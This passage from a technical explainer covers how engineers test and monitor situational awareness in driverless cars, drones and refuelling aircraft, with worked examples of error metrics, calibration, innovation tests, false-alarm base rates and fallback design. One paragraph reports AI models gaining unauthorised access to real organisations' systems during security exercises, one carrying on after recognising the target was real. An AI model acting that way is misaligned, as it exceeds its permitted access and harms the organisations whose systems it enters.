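A score can also describe the scene without testing whether the machine has understood it. Ruan, Ramesh and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Semantics-based Situational Awareness during Mobile Robot Deployments*, developed such a score for robots that search disaster sites, and tried it on a robot in a mock-up of one. Four indicators between 0 and 1 describe sensor noise, risk to the robot, signs of human activity and radiation. The overall score combines them, giving extra weight to high values:

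R = sum of S × e^(S ÷ 0.99), where S is the value of each indicator

A further formula then compresses R into a score from 0 to 1. A high score can help a human operator notice that a scene needs attention, but it can also result from a misunderstanding. If the robot mistakes a poison sign for an explosives sign, its risk indicator goes up, even though poison poses little risk to a robot. The formula also leaves almost no room to distinguish a mildly complicated scene from an extreme one, because with the published settings, four indicators at only 0.2 each already produce an overall score above 0.99.

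### Comparing predictions with what happened

Projection is easier to check than comprehension in one respect, because the ground truth arrives a few seconds later. Engineers usually measure the distance between where the software predicted an object would be and where it went:

average displacement error = mean distance between predicted and actual positions over the period

final displacement error = distance between them at the end of the period

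Suppose a pedestrian walks across the road at 1.5 metres per second and the software predicts that she will stand still. Its errors after 1, 2 and 3 seconds are 1.5, 3 and 4.5 metres, so the average displacement error is 3 metres and the final displacement error is 4.5 metres. The test should measure errors over at least the time the car needs to stop. A prediction accurate for only one second would not have helped in Tempe, where the car had to start braking more than two seconds before the collision.

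Many programs predict several possible paths for each object, and testers often score only the one closest to what the object actually did, which can be far too generous. Suppose a pedestrian crosses the road after a program predicted five paths on which she stands still and one on which she crosses. The crossing path may have no error, but if the program gave it a probability of 1%, the car may well drive on.

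Testers therefore need to check the probabilities too. A program is well calibrated if events it gives a 10% chance happen about 10% of the time. Suppose a car passes 1,000 pedestrians at the kerb and its software assigns each of them one of two probabilities of crossing.

| Stated chance of crossing | Pedestrians | Number who crossed | Observed frequency |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 900 | 36 | 4% |
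| 60% | 100 | 50 | 50% |

The calibration error is the average gap between stated and observed frequencies, weighted by the size of each group:

calibration error = 0.9 × |0.02 − 0.04| + 0.1 × |0.60 − 0.50| = 0.028

The software rated some pedestrians as almost certain to stay put, but they stepped out twice as often as it predicted, and the car is least prepared for them. The average gap of only 2.8 percentage points does not show this, so an assessor should look at each group separately, particularly the one with the lowest stated risk.

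Predictions can be well calibrated without being useful. In this example 86 of the 1,000 pedestrians crossed, so a program that gave everyone an 8.6% chance of crossing would be perfectly calibrated without distinguishing between any of them. The Brier score depends on how well a program distinguishes between pedestrians as well as on its calibration. It is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the pedestrian crossed and 0 if not, so lower is better. The program with two groups scores 0.061 and the one that treats everyone alike scores 0.079.

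However, the Brier score adds only a small penalty when a program rules out something that then happens. The largest penalty for any one case is 1, which adds only 0.001 to an average over 1,000 cases. A logarithmic score averages −ln(p), where p is the probability that the program gave to what actually happened, so the score is infinite if p is zero. This better reflects the danger in Tempe, where the designers had not included crossing away from a crosswalk as a goal.

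Recorded traffic is also imperfect ground truth because people react to the car. A pedestrian may stop because she sees the car coming, so a program that predicted she would cross was not necessarily wrong about what she meant to do. Simulations can show what she would have done if she had not seen the car, but only if the simulated pedestrians behave realistically.

### Weighting errors by what they change

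None of these measures shows whether an error matters. To find out, engineers can give the car's planning software the true scene, then give it the car's own picture of the scene, and compare the two plans:

action-weighted error = |braking planned from the true scene − braking planned from the car's picture|

Suppose a car is travelling at 13.9 metres per second (50 km/h) and brakes for anyone standing within 1.5 metres of the centre of its path. Two pedestrians are 30 metres ahead, and the car overestimates each one's distance from the centre by 1 metre. One is 0.8 metres from the centre, but the car estimates 1.8 metres. The other is on the pavement, 8 metres from the centre, and the car estimates 9 metres.

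| Pedestrian | Position error | Braking for the true position | Braking for the car's picture | Action-weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the car's path | 1 m | 3.2 m/s² | 0 | 3.2 m/s² |
| On the pavement | 1 m | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The position errors are equal, but only one of them would cause a collision.

Some planning software gives a probability to each possible action instead of choosing one. Engineers can then compare the two sets of probabilities with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

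divergence = sum over all actions of P × ln(P ÷ Q)

P is the probability of an action given the true scene, and Q is its probability given the car's picture. If the planner would brake with 95% probability given the true scene but only 10% given the car's picture, the divergence is 0.95 × ln(0.95 ÷ 0.10) + 0.05 × ln(0.05 ÷ 0.90) ≈ 2.0. For the pedestrian on the pavement, P and Q are the same for every action, so the divergence is 0.

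This measure shows that the plan changed but not whether it became more dangerous. If the probabilities in the example are swapped, so that the car brakes hard for no reason, the divergence is about 2.4, higher than for failing to brake for a person. The effort-based metrics described earlier avoid this problem by measuring missed objects and false detections separately.

A more serious weakness is that the result depends on the planner. Suppose a planner never expects anyone to cross away from a crosswalk. It may make the same plan whether the car labels a woman at the roadside as a pedestrian or as an unknown object, so mislabeling her appears harmless. Uber's software was close to this case, and an action-weighted score based on its own planner could have missed the problem. An assessor should therefore use a separate reference planner, or calculate how hard the car would have to brake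 directly from the true scene.

### Systems that hold no list of objects

All these tests are harder to apply to cars that steer with a single neural network, because such cars may have no labelled list of objects to compare with ground truth. Engineers can train a small separate program, called a probe, to work out a pedestrian's position from the network's internal values. If the probe succeeds, the information is present in the network, but the network may not use it to steer.

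Some driving models can also answer questions in ordinary language, such as whether the pedestrian ahead is about to cross. A model that answers correctly may still drive unsafely, because it may produce its answers and its steering through partly separate processes. Even in people, scores on awareness questions account for at most about a fifth of the variation in performance. Testers have to measure how well each model's answers predict its driving by asking it about a scene and then letting it drive through that scene in simulation.

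Suppose a model answers a question about each of 1,000 scenes. It drives unsafely in 18 of the 900 scenes where its answer is correct and in 4 of the 100 where its answer is wrong. Unsafe driving is twice as common after a wrong answer (4% versus 2%), so the answers help predict it. But 18 of the 22 unsafe drives followed a correct answer, so a pass mark based on the answers would miss most of them.

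Testers can avoid relying on answers by changing one detail of a simulated scene and watching what the car does. They might run the same scene with the pedestrian walking towards the road and then away from it. If the car brakes identically in both, it is not using her direction of travel. They could look for the weakness in Uber's software by removing only the crosswalk markings. If the car then brakes much later, its prediction depends too heavily on the markings. This method works for any design, but it tests awareness and decision together and covers only the details testers think to change.

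Software agents can also misjudge their surroundings. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes how the company's Claude models gained unauthorised access to the real systems of three organisations during security exercises. The instructions described a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left the internet reachable. For most of each run the models treated real systems as part of the exercise, and Anthropic writes that Claude's situational awareness "was wrong". One model later concluded that its target was real and stopped. An older model, Opus 4.7, reached the same conclusion in all four of its runs but carried on, reasoning in two of them that the real company must be part of the exercise. A test that checked only whether the models recognised that the target was real would have given both credit.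 Anthropic cautions that these were isolated incidents and not a controlled comparison. Its account of what the models recognised also relies on their written reasoning, which may not fully reflect how they chose their actions.

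## Detecting lost awareness during operation

The tests described so far compare a system's understanding of its situation with ground truth, which is rarely available in service. A runtime monitor, which checks the system while it operates, therefore has to infer errors from indirect signs. In *Statistical Analysis and Runtime Monitoring for an AI-based Autonomous Centerline Tracking System*, He and Schumann describe a monitor for an uncrewed aircraft that taxis along a runway by camera. They point out that the signals it checks come from the system itself and so cannot contain the true values. They therefore use a flight simulator beforehand, where the true position is available, to find the conditions in which each of two neural networks steers well. The monitor later uses those results to judge which network to trust. The method works only for conditions that the simulator covered.

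Other monitors rely on one or more of six signs:

| Sign | What the monitor reads | What raises an alarm | What it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensor health | Self-tests, message times, image quality | A missing, late or corrupted signal | Good data that the software misinterprets |
| Disagreement between sensors | Objects reported by separate sensors | An object that only some of them report | Errors that the sensors share |
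| Surprise | Each measurement and its predicted value | A gap too large for the stated uncertainty | Undetected objects and constant errors |
| Stated uncertainty | The software's confidence scores | Low confidence | Confident mistakes |
| Unfamiliar input | Images or a network's internal values | Data unlike the training data | Mistakes on familiar data |
| Departure from the operational design domain | Place, speed, weather, time of day | A value outside the approved limits | Failures within the limits |

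### Faulty sensors and sensors that disagree

Sensor health is the easiest sign to check. *Safety Monitoring of Machine Learning Perception Functions* (Ferreira, Guérin and colleagues, 2024) lists hardware faults such as shifted pixels and random noise, which engineers can address by adjusting the sensor or adding a backup. But a system can lack awareness even when its sensors work, as the crash in Tempe showed.

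Comparing sensors can reveal some of the mistakes that self-tests miss. The monitor in *Connected Dependability Cage* (2026) compares the outputs of several independent perception programs. It does this only within a safe zone that contains the immediate hazards, because comparing every object would produce frequent alarms about distant ones that don't matter. A majority of the programs must confirm each object in the zone, and the monitor raises a flag if their outputs differ by more than the tolerances derived from a hazard analysis.

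The monitor also excludes inconsistent reports from the car's combined picture, which could be dangerous. Suppose a laser scanner detects a pedestrian in dark clothing at night, but two camera programs miss her. The monitor excludes the scanner's report because it disagrees with the majority, and this removes her from the picture. Her safety then depends entirely on how the car responds to the flag.

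*Mining Cross-Modal Perception Gaps in Autonomous Driving* (2026) measures disagreement between camera and laser scanner for each object and relates it to the object's attributes, because an overall rate would also hide which objects cause the disagreement.

### The innovation test

A monitor can also compare each measurement with what the system expected. Many vehicles track objects with a Kalman filter, a program that predicts where an object will be, measures where it appears to be, and corrects its estimate. The difference between measurement and prediction is called the innovation, written ν. The filter also calculates a matrix S, which describes how large the innovation should typically be, given the uncertainty of both the prediction and the sensor. The normalised innovation squared combines the two:

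normalised innovation squared = νᵀS⁻¹ν

If errors in different directions are unrelated, this means squaring each miss, dividing it by its expected variance and adding the results. Suppose a pedestrian appears 3 metres further along the road than predicted and 1 metre further to the side, and both variances are 1 square metre:

3² ÷ 1 + 1² ÷ 1 = 10

When the filter's assumptions hold, these values follow a chi-squared distribution with as many degrees of freedom as the measurement has dimensions. In two dimensions, 99% of values fall below 9.21, so a value of 10 raises an alarm. A filter that is working properly produces a value above 10 only about once in 150 measurements.

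The test finds errors larger than the filter's stated uncertainty, and these may be small. If the variance along the road were 4 instead of 1, the same errors would give 9 ÷ 4 + 1 = 3.25, which is too low to raise an alarm. A filter that reports very large uncertainty could pass every time even if its estimates were useless, so a monitor should also set a limit on the uncertainty itself.

The test's advantage is that it needs no ground truth. *Kalman Filter Auto-tuning through Enforcing Chi-Squared Normalized Error Distributions with Bayesian Optimization* (2023) explains that a similar statistic uses the filter's actual error instead of the innovation, but that engineers can calculate it only in simulation or with an external reference system.

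With a 99% limit, 1% of measurements raise an alarm even when nothing is wrong. At 10 measurements per second, that is one false alarm every 10 seconds for each tracked object. Averaging over 10 two-dimensional measurements lowers the 99% limit on the average to about 3.8, so the monitor can detect smaller but persistent errors, though it must wait a second for the measurements. *Invariant Extended Kalman Filtering Using Two Position Receivers for Extended Pose Estimation* (2021) divides the average by the number of dimensions, so a sound filter scores about 1. A higher score means the filter is overconfident or biased, and a lower one means it overstates its uncertainty.

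Trackers commonly discard measurements that are far from the prediction, since these may belong to another object. *Selection-Induced Contraction of Innovation Statistics in Gated Kalman Filters* (2025) shows that the usual interpretation of innovation statistics is no longer valid for the measurements that remain. Suppose the real misses in two dimensions are typically twice as large as the filter calculates. The normalized innovation squared should average 8 instead of 2. But if the tracker discards every measurement above 9.21, the rest average only about 3.7, and the problem looks much milder than it is. A monitor should also count the discarded measurements, which in this example are nearly a third of the total.

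Delays can make a working sensor look faulty. According to *Real-Time Sensor Anomaly Detection and Recovery in Connected Automated Vehicle Sensors* (2019), the test gives meaningful results only if innovations average zero, and a delay can prevent this. If a position report about a car moving at 10 metres per second arrives half a second late, it is 5 metres out even though the sensor is working correctly.

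The same idea can reveal surprising behaviour. *DRARL* (2025) describes a way to find out why a self-driving system disengaged. The method generates 1,000 possible future states for each road user, fits a probability distribution to them, and flags anyone whose actual movement had a probability below 0.01%. In one case it flagged a pedestrian who had seemed likely to give way but sped up instead. However, 1,000 samples provide little information about 1-in-10,000 events, so the result depends heavily on the shape of the fitted distribution.

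### Errors that all sensors share

Neither disagreement nor surprise reveals a bias that affects every sensor equally. Suppose a pedestrian's true position across the road is x, and both the camera and the laser scanner place her b metres too far to the left, with small random errors n₁ and n₂. After a few measurements the filter also predicts x + b, so the bias cancels out:

innovation = (x + b + n₁) − (x + b) = n₁

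disagreement = (x + b + n₁) − (x + b + n₂) = n₁ − n₂

Both signs look normal whether b is 10 centimetres or 10 metres.

This could happen if a knock turned a bracket that holds both sensors. A turn of 2 degrees would shift the measured position of a pedestrian 30 metres ahead by about 1 metre, so someone in the car's lane could appear to be outside it. As the car approached at 10 metres per second, the offset would shrink by about 35 centimetres per second, and the filter would estimate that the pedestrian was walking slowly sideways.

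To find the bias, the monitor needs information that does not depend on the bracket, such as a surveyed landmark. It could also use the car's wheel sensors and steering angle to calculate how parked cars should appear to move, and detect that they all drift sideways. Burton and McDermid (2023) argue more generally in *Closing the gaps* that when a system's model completely omits something relevant, correcting the omission requires measures external to the system.

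If the camera and the scanner both miss a pedestrian, that is a shared error too. Their outputs agree, and the filter has no track of her from which to calculate an innovation.

### Confidence and unfamiliar input

Detection software usually attaches a confidence score to each object it detects, but an object it has missed has no score. *TRIM* (Yatbaz, Koufos and Dianati, 2026) tested whether a low maximum score in a frame could warn of missed objects. The measure was the AUROC, the chance that a monitor gives a higher risk score to a randomly chosen frame with missed objects than to one without. The confidence score had an AUROC of 0.436, below the 0.5 expected from guessing. This is likely because frames with missed objects tend to be crowded, and a crowded frame usually contains at least one object that is easy to detect and so gets a high score.

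Engineers can also estimate uncertainty by running a network several times with random parts switched off and measuring how much its answers vary. *Collision Risk Estimation via Loss Prediction in End-to-End Autonomous Driving* (Xiong, Liu and colleagues, 2025) tested this method as a collision warning. It reached an AUROC of 0.64 on recorded driving but 0.50, no better than chance, in simulated dangerous scenes.

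Software is more likely to fail on data unlike its training data, so some monitors look for unfamiliar input. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple monitor built for a network that finds the runway in pictures taken during landing. The monitor measures each picture's brightness, colour saturation, randomness and number of edges, and rejects the picture if any value is extreme compared with the training pictures. If each check rejected 1% of ordinary pictures, independently of the others, the four together would reject about 4%.

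Unfamiliar input is an imperfect sign that a network will make a mistake. A network trained only on clear days may cope well with light snow but miss a pedestrian on a clear day. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (2022) therefore defines the perfect monitor as one that rejects exactly the inputs the network gets wrong. Retraining the network can change which inputs those are, so developers need to test the monitor again each time.

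A monitor of this kind can examine the network's internal values. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Learning Assurance of a Vision-Based Landing System* (2026) notes that guidance from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency lists the input, the output and the "situation representation" as things to monitor. The paper argues that established methods exist for the first two but not for the representation. It proposes checking whether the landing network's internal values include the features it normally relies on, and discarding its estimate if they don't. This check comes closer to measuring awareness itself than the other signs do, although the network could still estimate the wrong position when the features are present.

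Developers can measure how often a detector of unfamiliar input raises false alarms, because they have plenty of ordinary data. But *Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* (2022) points out that they cannot measure its absolute detection rate, because nobody has a representative sample of all unfamiliar input.

### Checking the operational design domain

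A monitor can often check the limits of the operational design domain with simple rules, which are easier to verify than a neural network. For the runway detector, Dario and colleagues check whether the aircraft is within 3 nautical miles of the runway, no more than 4 degrees to either side, and within set limits for its descent path and orientation. The aircraft's position has to come from other instruments, because the images alone may not show it.

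The researchers' domain also requires clear daylight, but their data contain no weather records, so the monitor cannot check this. When they add artificial fog to the images, the recorded position stays the same and the rules still pass. They therefore run three monitors in series: one for the domain, one for unfamiliar input and one for the network's internal values.

*Integrating Testing and Operation-related Quantitative Evidences in Assurance Cases to Argue Safety* shows that a nearly perfect check may, by itself, miss many of the cases in which a component is outside its approved scope. In its example, a component is approved for use in Germany, and use abroad makes up half of these cases. A location check that catches 99% of use abroad therefore detects only 0.5 × 0.99 = 49.5% of the total.

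### How well recent monitors perform

Three recent evaluations tested monitors for different failures. Yatbaz and colleagues looked for objects that a laser-based detector missed, Xiong and colleagues looked for planned paths that would lead to a collision, and *Knowledge-Guided Failure Prediction* (Zimmermann, Holzbach and Lerch, 2026) looked for people missed in photographs.

| Failure | Test data | Detection | False alarms | Warning time |
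|---|---|---|---|---|
| Missed objects | 6,019 frames of real driving | 80% of bad frames, or 95% | 50% of good frames, or 76% | Not measured |
| Planned collisions | About 50 minutes of real driving | 34–54% of episodes, or 71–84% | One every 2 minutes, or one every 30 seconds | Not reported; alarms count from 3 seconds before an episode until its end |
| Missed people | 2,693 photographs | Share of people detected in accepted photographs rises from 64.3% to 84.5% | 5% | Not applicable |

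The monitor for missed objects uses the detector's internal values over four frames to estimate the chance that the detector has missed something up to 50 metres ahead, in a corridor 11 metres wide. The detector missed something in 918 of the 6,019 frames, or 15%. At the setting that catches 80% of these frames, the monitor would flag about 734 of them, along with 2,560 frames in which nothing was missed, so about 22% of its alarms would be right. That is only slightly better than the 15% expected from flagging frames at random. Yatbaz and colleagues therefore present the monitor as a supplement to other evidence, not as a safety mechanism on its own.

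They also tested a version of the monitor that predicts failures in later frames. Its AUROC fell only from 0.692 for the current frame to 0.687 for 1.5 seconds ahead and 0.668 for 2.5 seconds ahead. If the detector misses an object now, it may still miss it 1.5 seconds later, so these results don't mean that the monitor gives 1.5 seconds' warning.

Xiong and colleagues' monitor reads the internal values and predictions of a network that plans the car's path. A "collision" means that the planned path would have come within 1 metre of another road user, not that the recorded car crashed. The four planners tested began a new collision episode every 26 to 45 seconds, far more often than an approved vehicle should. The researchers say that 50 minutes of driving is too short to measure a more realistic rate, such as one false alarm per hour.

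The planner had not detected the other road user in 11% to 21% of the collisions. With the false positive rate fixed at 10%, a simpler version of the monitor caught a smaller share of these collisions than of the others. In a simulation, braking when the monitor raised an alarm reduced the collision rate from 63.9% to 23.7%. However, every simulated scenario was dangerous, so the test could not measure how often the car would brake needlessly in ordinary traffic.

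Both driving monitors were tested on journeys that their developers had not used to build them. But the journeys came from the same dataset, nuScenes, so the tests do not show how well the monitors would work with different sensors or unfamiliar kinds of failure.

Zimmermann and colleagues tested unfamiliar pictures, including cartoons, tattoos and scenes in bad weather, without changing the alarm threshold. In the pictures that the monitor accepted, the detector found an average of only 34% of the people. Bad weather is more relevant to a car than cartoons or tattoos, and in those scenes the detector found 71%, compared with 84.5% in ordinary photographs. A threshold set under familiar conditions may therefore offer much less protection under unfamiliar ones.

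Simulation can show whether an alarm comes early enough to be useful. *Dual Stress* (2026) reran 85 simulated collisions with full braking from the moment its monitor raised an alarm, and this prevented 82 of them. It did not test braking at other moments, so it is unclear how much of the benefit came from the monitor's timing.

Warning time also depends on which event counts as the failure. *Gating Before Commitment* (2026) replays a crash in which a car ran off a rural road after meeting an oncoming pickup. In the replay, an alarm raised as the pickup passed would give 0.17 seconds of warning before the car starts to drift, or 0.4 seconds before it leaves its safe corridor.

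### Why most alarms may be false

A monitor can have excellent detection and false-alarm rates and still be wrong nearly every time it raises an alarm. Suppose a vehicle's awareness is inadequate in 1 minute out of 10,000. A monitor checks it once a minute, detects 99% of the inadequate minutes and raises a false alarm in 1% of the adequate ones. In a million minutes:

- awareness is inadequate in 100 minutes, and the monitor detects 99 of them
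- awareness is adequate in 999,900 minutes, and the monitor raises a false alarm in 9,999 of them

Only 99 of the 10,098 alarms are right, or about 1%. For half of the alarms to be right, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 10,000.

One way to reduce false alarms is to check twice and raise an alarm only if both checks find a problem. If errors in the two checks are independent, the false-alarm rate falls from 1% to 0.01%, and about half of the alarms are correct. But conditions that cause a false alarm in the first check, such as low sun, will often cause one in the second. If the second check repeats half of the first check's false alarms, the rate falls only to 0.5%.

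| Rule for raising an alarm | Detection | False alarms | Share of alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| One check | 99% | 1% | 1% |
| Both of two checks, independent errors | 98% | 0.01% | 49% |
| Both of two checks, half of false alarms persist | 98% | 0.5% | 2% |
| Either of two checks, independent errors | 99.99% | 2% | 0.5% |

Waiting for a second check delays the response, and the monitor will miss any lapse that ends before that check. A car at 50 km/h travels 14 metres for every second of waiting. In Tempe, the software's one-second wait used up most of the time left before the collision.

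Combining two different signs avoids the wait, and their errors are more likely to be independent. However, a monitor that requires both signs misses any failure that only one of them reveals. If two independent signs each detect 80% of failures, both will flag only 64%, while at least one will flag 96%. Signs can also fail together. Fog alone may set off three alarms by making the picture look unfamiliar, lowering the confidence scores and causing the sensors to disagree.

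Limiting the monitor to objects near the car's path removes many irrelevant alarms but gives less warning of hazards still outside that area. Developers therefore have to decide how many missed failures they will accept to avoid needless interventions. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) counts such interventions as a loss of availability. Dario and colleagues measure this trade-off by recording how many dangerous images a monitor rejects, how many it lets through and how many safe images it rejects.

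### Checking the monitor against reconstructed truth

Ground truth is missing during operation, but engineers can often reconstruct it later from recordings. A pedestrian who is half hidden at 40 metres may be obvious at 15, and engineers can trace her path backwards from there. *Self-Assessment for Single-Object Tracking in Clutter Using Subjective Logic* (2022) mentions a similar technique called smoothing, which estimates each past position from the measurements before and after it. Researchers have used smoothing to improve tests for outliers and for errors in a filter's model.

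Labelling the recordings by hand is slow. For a drone's vision system, *Introspective Perception* (2016) avoids labelling hours of video by reconstructing the surroundings in three dimensions from pairs of camera images. *Failure Prediction for Autonomous Driving* (Hecker, Dai and Van Gool, 2018) counts a driving model's departures from human drivers' manoeuvres as failures. This takes little effort, but it also counts safe manoeuvres as failures when they differ from the human driver's.

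Reconstruction can uncover long lapses. In one nuScenes scene, *Effort-Based Criticality Metrics for Evaluating 3D Perception Errors in Autonomous Driving* found that a detector missed a vehicle ahead in the same lane for 38 frames. If these were the dataset's labelled frames, which occur twice per second, the lapse lasted about 19 seconds. Engineers can then check whether a monitor would have raised an alarm during the lapse and how soon.

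They can also compare the filter's true error with its stated uncertainty. In the example of the turned bracket, the pedestrian's position was wrong by about 1 metre. If the filter's stated standard deviation was 0.3 metres, the squared error divided by the variance is 1² ÷ 0.3² ≈ 11, well above the 99% limit of 6.63 for one dimension. The innovation test would not have detected this error in the same recording. But the reconstructed position must come from other instruments, such as a roadside camera, because anyone labelling data from the turned sensors would put the pedestrian in the same wrong place.

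Engineers also need to review a random sample of the driving in which the monitor raised no alarm. If the vehicle saves only the moments around alarms, engineers can count the false alarms but not the failures the monitor missed.

Such a sample has to be very large when failures are rare. To show with 95% confidence that a monitor detects at least 99% of failures, developers would have to test it on about 300 failures without a miss. If awareness is inadequate in one minute out of every 10,000, they would have to review about 3 million minutes, or 50,000 hours, of driving to find that many. They can collect failures faster by causing them deliberately, for example by covering a sensor or adding fog to recorded images, but the result then applies only to the kinds of failure they thought to cause.

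## Deciding when the system should stop or hand over

An alarm that is right only 1% of the time may still be worth obeying if stopping costs little and carrying on could kill someone. A simple rule compares the two. Let p be the probability that the system's awareness is inadequate, given what its monitor reports. Let L be the expected harm if the system carries on with inadequate awareness, and W the harm of withdrawing, for example by stopping. Carrying on costs p × L on average, so the system should withdraw when:

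p × L > W, or p > W/L

Suppose carrying on with inadequate awareness does 200 units of harm on average, and stopping on a quiet street does 1 unit. W/L, the harm of stopping divided by the harm of carrying on, is 1/200, or 0.5%. An alarm that is right 1% of the time exceeds this, so the car should stop. In the fast lane of a motorway, another vehicle may hit the stopped car from behind. If stopping there does 4 units of harm, W/L is 1/50, or 2%, and the same alarm no longer justifies stopping.

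### What the rule assumes

The rule needs a well-calibrated probability, but calibration in one place or type of weather may not hold in another, because failures are more common in some conditions than others.

It also assumes that stopping does the same harm whether or not the car's picture is adequate. In practice a car with a poor picture may stop in front of a lorry it has not detected. If W₀ is the harm of stopping with an adequate picture and W₁ the harm of stopping with an inadequate one, the car should stop when:

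p > W₀ ÷ (L − W₁ + W₀)

With L at 200, W₀ at 1 and W₁ at 101, the threshold is 1%, twice as high as before. If W₁ is also 200, the threshold is 100%, so stopping never helps. A fallback is therefore useful only if it depends less on the picture than normal driving does.

The rule also requires numerical estimates of the harms. Neogi, Young and Dill, in *Establishing the Assurance Efficacy of Automated Risk Mitigation Strategies*, warn that such estimates are hard to validate for systems still being designed, because rare events and unforeseen interactions can make them wrong. They also warn against choosing a response only because it reduces total risk the most, since another response might prevent more deaths. The rule can allow for this by giving deaths more weight in L, but how much more is a matter of judgement. An assessor can at least check whether the decision changes across the plausible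 values of W/L. If p is 10%, for example, the decision is the same whether W/L is 1/200 or 1/50.

Frequent stops are a problem even when the rule justifies each one. The monitor in the earlier base-rate example would stop the car about once every 99 minutes, nearly always because of a false alarm. On quiet streets, stopping at every alarm would do about half as much harm as ignoring them all, but few passengers would tolerate it, so designers add milder responses.

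### What each response needs to know

| Response | What the car still needs to know | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Slow down | The course of its lane and the traffic behind | Gains time but does not remove the fault |
| Widen margins | Where the objects are and how much room there is | Does nothing for an object the car has missed |
| Ask a remote operator | That it needs help, with images that show the problem | The link may fail or the operator may be busy |
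| Hand over to a driver | Enough to keep driving safely until the driver is ready | The driver may need too long |
| Stop in the lane | The lane ahead for a few seconds and the traffic behind | Blocks the road |
| Pull over and park | The kerb, a free space and anyone alongside | Needs almost the whole picture |

Slowing down is often the best first step. Under the braking assumptions used earlier, a car needs 31 metres to stop from 50 km/h but 13 metres from 30 km/h. Slowing down also gives its sensors more time to observe whatever caused the alarm.

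A car can't choose a safe place to stop if it can't detect its surroundings. Designers can partly solve this by having the car plan a stopping path in advance and update it several times a second. If the cameras fail, the car follows the latest path.

Such a path soon goes out of date. A car travelling at 10 metres per second and braking at 5 metres per second squared stops in 2 seconds, and a pedestrian walking at 1.5 metres per second moves 3 metres in that time. If the car instead drives on for 20 seconds to reach a parking space, the pedestrian could be 30 metres from where the car last detected her. A stored path can therefore support a quick stop in the lane but not a drive to the kerb among other road users. It also fails if the car's model of its surroundings was already wrong when it chose the path.

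Neogi and colleagues describe a small NASA drone that responds according to how urgent a warning is. A separate unit called Safeguard warns when the drone is approaching a limit, such as the edge of a no-fly zone. After an early warning, the drone holds its position and waits for the pilot to decide. After an urgent alert, it lands immediately. Another program estimates the risk from the battery, engine, wind and people nearby, and can recommend hovering, flying back to the launch site or landing elsewhere. Before sending a command, the software checks that the autopilot can carry it out in its current state.

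This last check matters because a drone that has lost satellite positioning may be unable to hold its position or fly home. It can still descend, but without information about who is underneath. Neogi and colleagues report that the developers identified more than 90,000 possible software test cases, narrowed them down to 92 distinct failure cases, fixed the errors these exposed and tested them all again. Such tests can show that the drone follows its table of responses, but not that the warnings come at the right moment.

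### A simpler system in reserve

Runtime assurance makes the switch to a fallback part of the system's design. ASTM's *Standard Practice for Methods to Safely Bound Flight Behavior of Unmanned Aircraft* (2021), a standard known as F3269, describes five parts:

- **Complex function:** the software that normally does the job, such as a neural network, which nobody has proved to the usual aviation standards
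- **Input manager:** a component that checks incoming data before the other proven parts use it
- **Safety monitor:** a component that watches the complex function, the aircraft's behaviour or both
- **Switch:** a component that passes control to whichever function the monitor selects
- **Recovery function:** a proven function, preferably simple, that keeps the aircraft safe or returns it to safety

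The idea dates from the 1990s. Nagarajan, Kannan and colleagues, in *ASTM F3269*, trace it to work on control systems that one early researcher summed up as "using simplicity to control complexity". It is attractive for approval because engineers have to prove only the simpler parts to the full standard. They may be able to improve the neural network without repeating the whole approval process.

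The aircraft needs a monitor that can detect misbehaviour and a recovery function that can deal with it for every condition in which it operates. Nagarajan and colleagues explain that if either is missing, the designer has to develop it or forbid operation in that condition. This requirement is hard for driverless cars to meet. The monitor for missed objects discussed earlier raised far too many false alarms to serve as a proven safety monitor.

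The method works best when a few reliable measurements define safety. A German cargo drone project used it to enforce a geofence, a boundary on the map. The system ends the flight if the drone crosses it. This monitor needs little more than the drone's position, whereas a monitor that must detect pedestrians the main system has missed needs perception almost as good as that system's.

Even a geofence fails if the monitor receives the same wrong position as the autopilot. The input manager should prevent this by comparing independent measurements. For example, if satellite positioning shows the drone hovering while its airspeed and heading imply it is moving, at least one source may be wrong, although wind could explain the difference.

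### Refuelling in the air

In 2023 Costello and Xu, in *Using a run time assurance approach for certifying autonomy within naval aviation*, applied the method to an uncrewed aircraft taking fuel from a tanker. The tanker trails a hose with a drogue at the end, a basket 24 inches (61 cm) across. The receiving aircraft has to push its fuel probe into a coupler in the middle of the basket, with an error of less than 4 inches (10 cm). Costello and Xu propose the following sequence:

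1. The aircraft moves to the pre-contact position, 5 to 20 feet (1.5 to 6 metres) behind the drogue.
2. Its vision system searches for the drogue, but only inside an imaginary cylinder behind the tanker, 10 feet (3 metres) wide and 20 feet (6 metres) long. It ignores anything outside, such as the tanker's exhaust nozzles.
3. The aircraft steers itself towards the drogue while the tip of its probe stays inside an imaginary cone that narrows towards the coupler. A monitor tracks the tip's current and predicted position.
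4. If the tip leaves the cone or is about to, predictable, pre-set guidance takes over, slows the aircraft and returns it to the pre-contact position. It can then try again.

The indicator is the position of the probe tip, the threshold is the surface of the cone, and the trigger sends the aircraft back. Dropping back is a good fallback because it needs less awareness than the task. The aircraft has to know where the tanker is, which satellite positioning on both aircraft can provide, but it does not have to find the drogue. This fallback also needs empty space to retreat into, which a car in traffic seldom has.

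However, the cone starts from wherever the vision system places the drogue. If the vision system places it 2 feet too far to the left but still inside the cylinder, the cone also moves 2 feet to the left, and the monitor registers the probe as perfectly aligned when the probe is on course to miss the basket. The cylinder limits the size of this error, which helps protect the tanker, but the monitor does not detect errors within that limit. Satellite positioning is not precise enough to check the final approach either. Costello and Xu assume that it is accurate to 4 inches, which is the entire margin for contact.

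Costello and Xu's paper is a proposal without flight-test data, and flight tests would have to determine the size of the cone. They report that experts from the US Defense Department, NASA and industry considered the approach a likely way to approve autonomous behaviour within a limited area. Emergencies, hardware faults, sensor limitations and cyberattacks still need study.

### Switching early enough

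A backup is useless if it takes control too late. In its 2017 edition, ASTM divides the time a recovery takes into the delays before the aircraft responds and the recovery manoeuvre itself, and allows designers to add a buffer. In simplified form, the switch comes early enough if:

time left before the limit > input delay + decision delay + start-up delay + manoeuvre time + buffer

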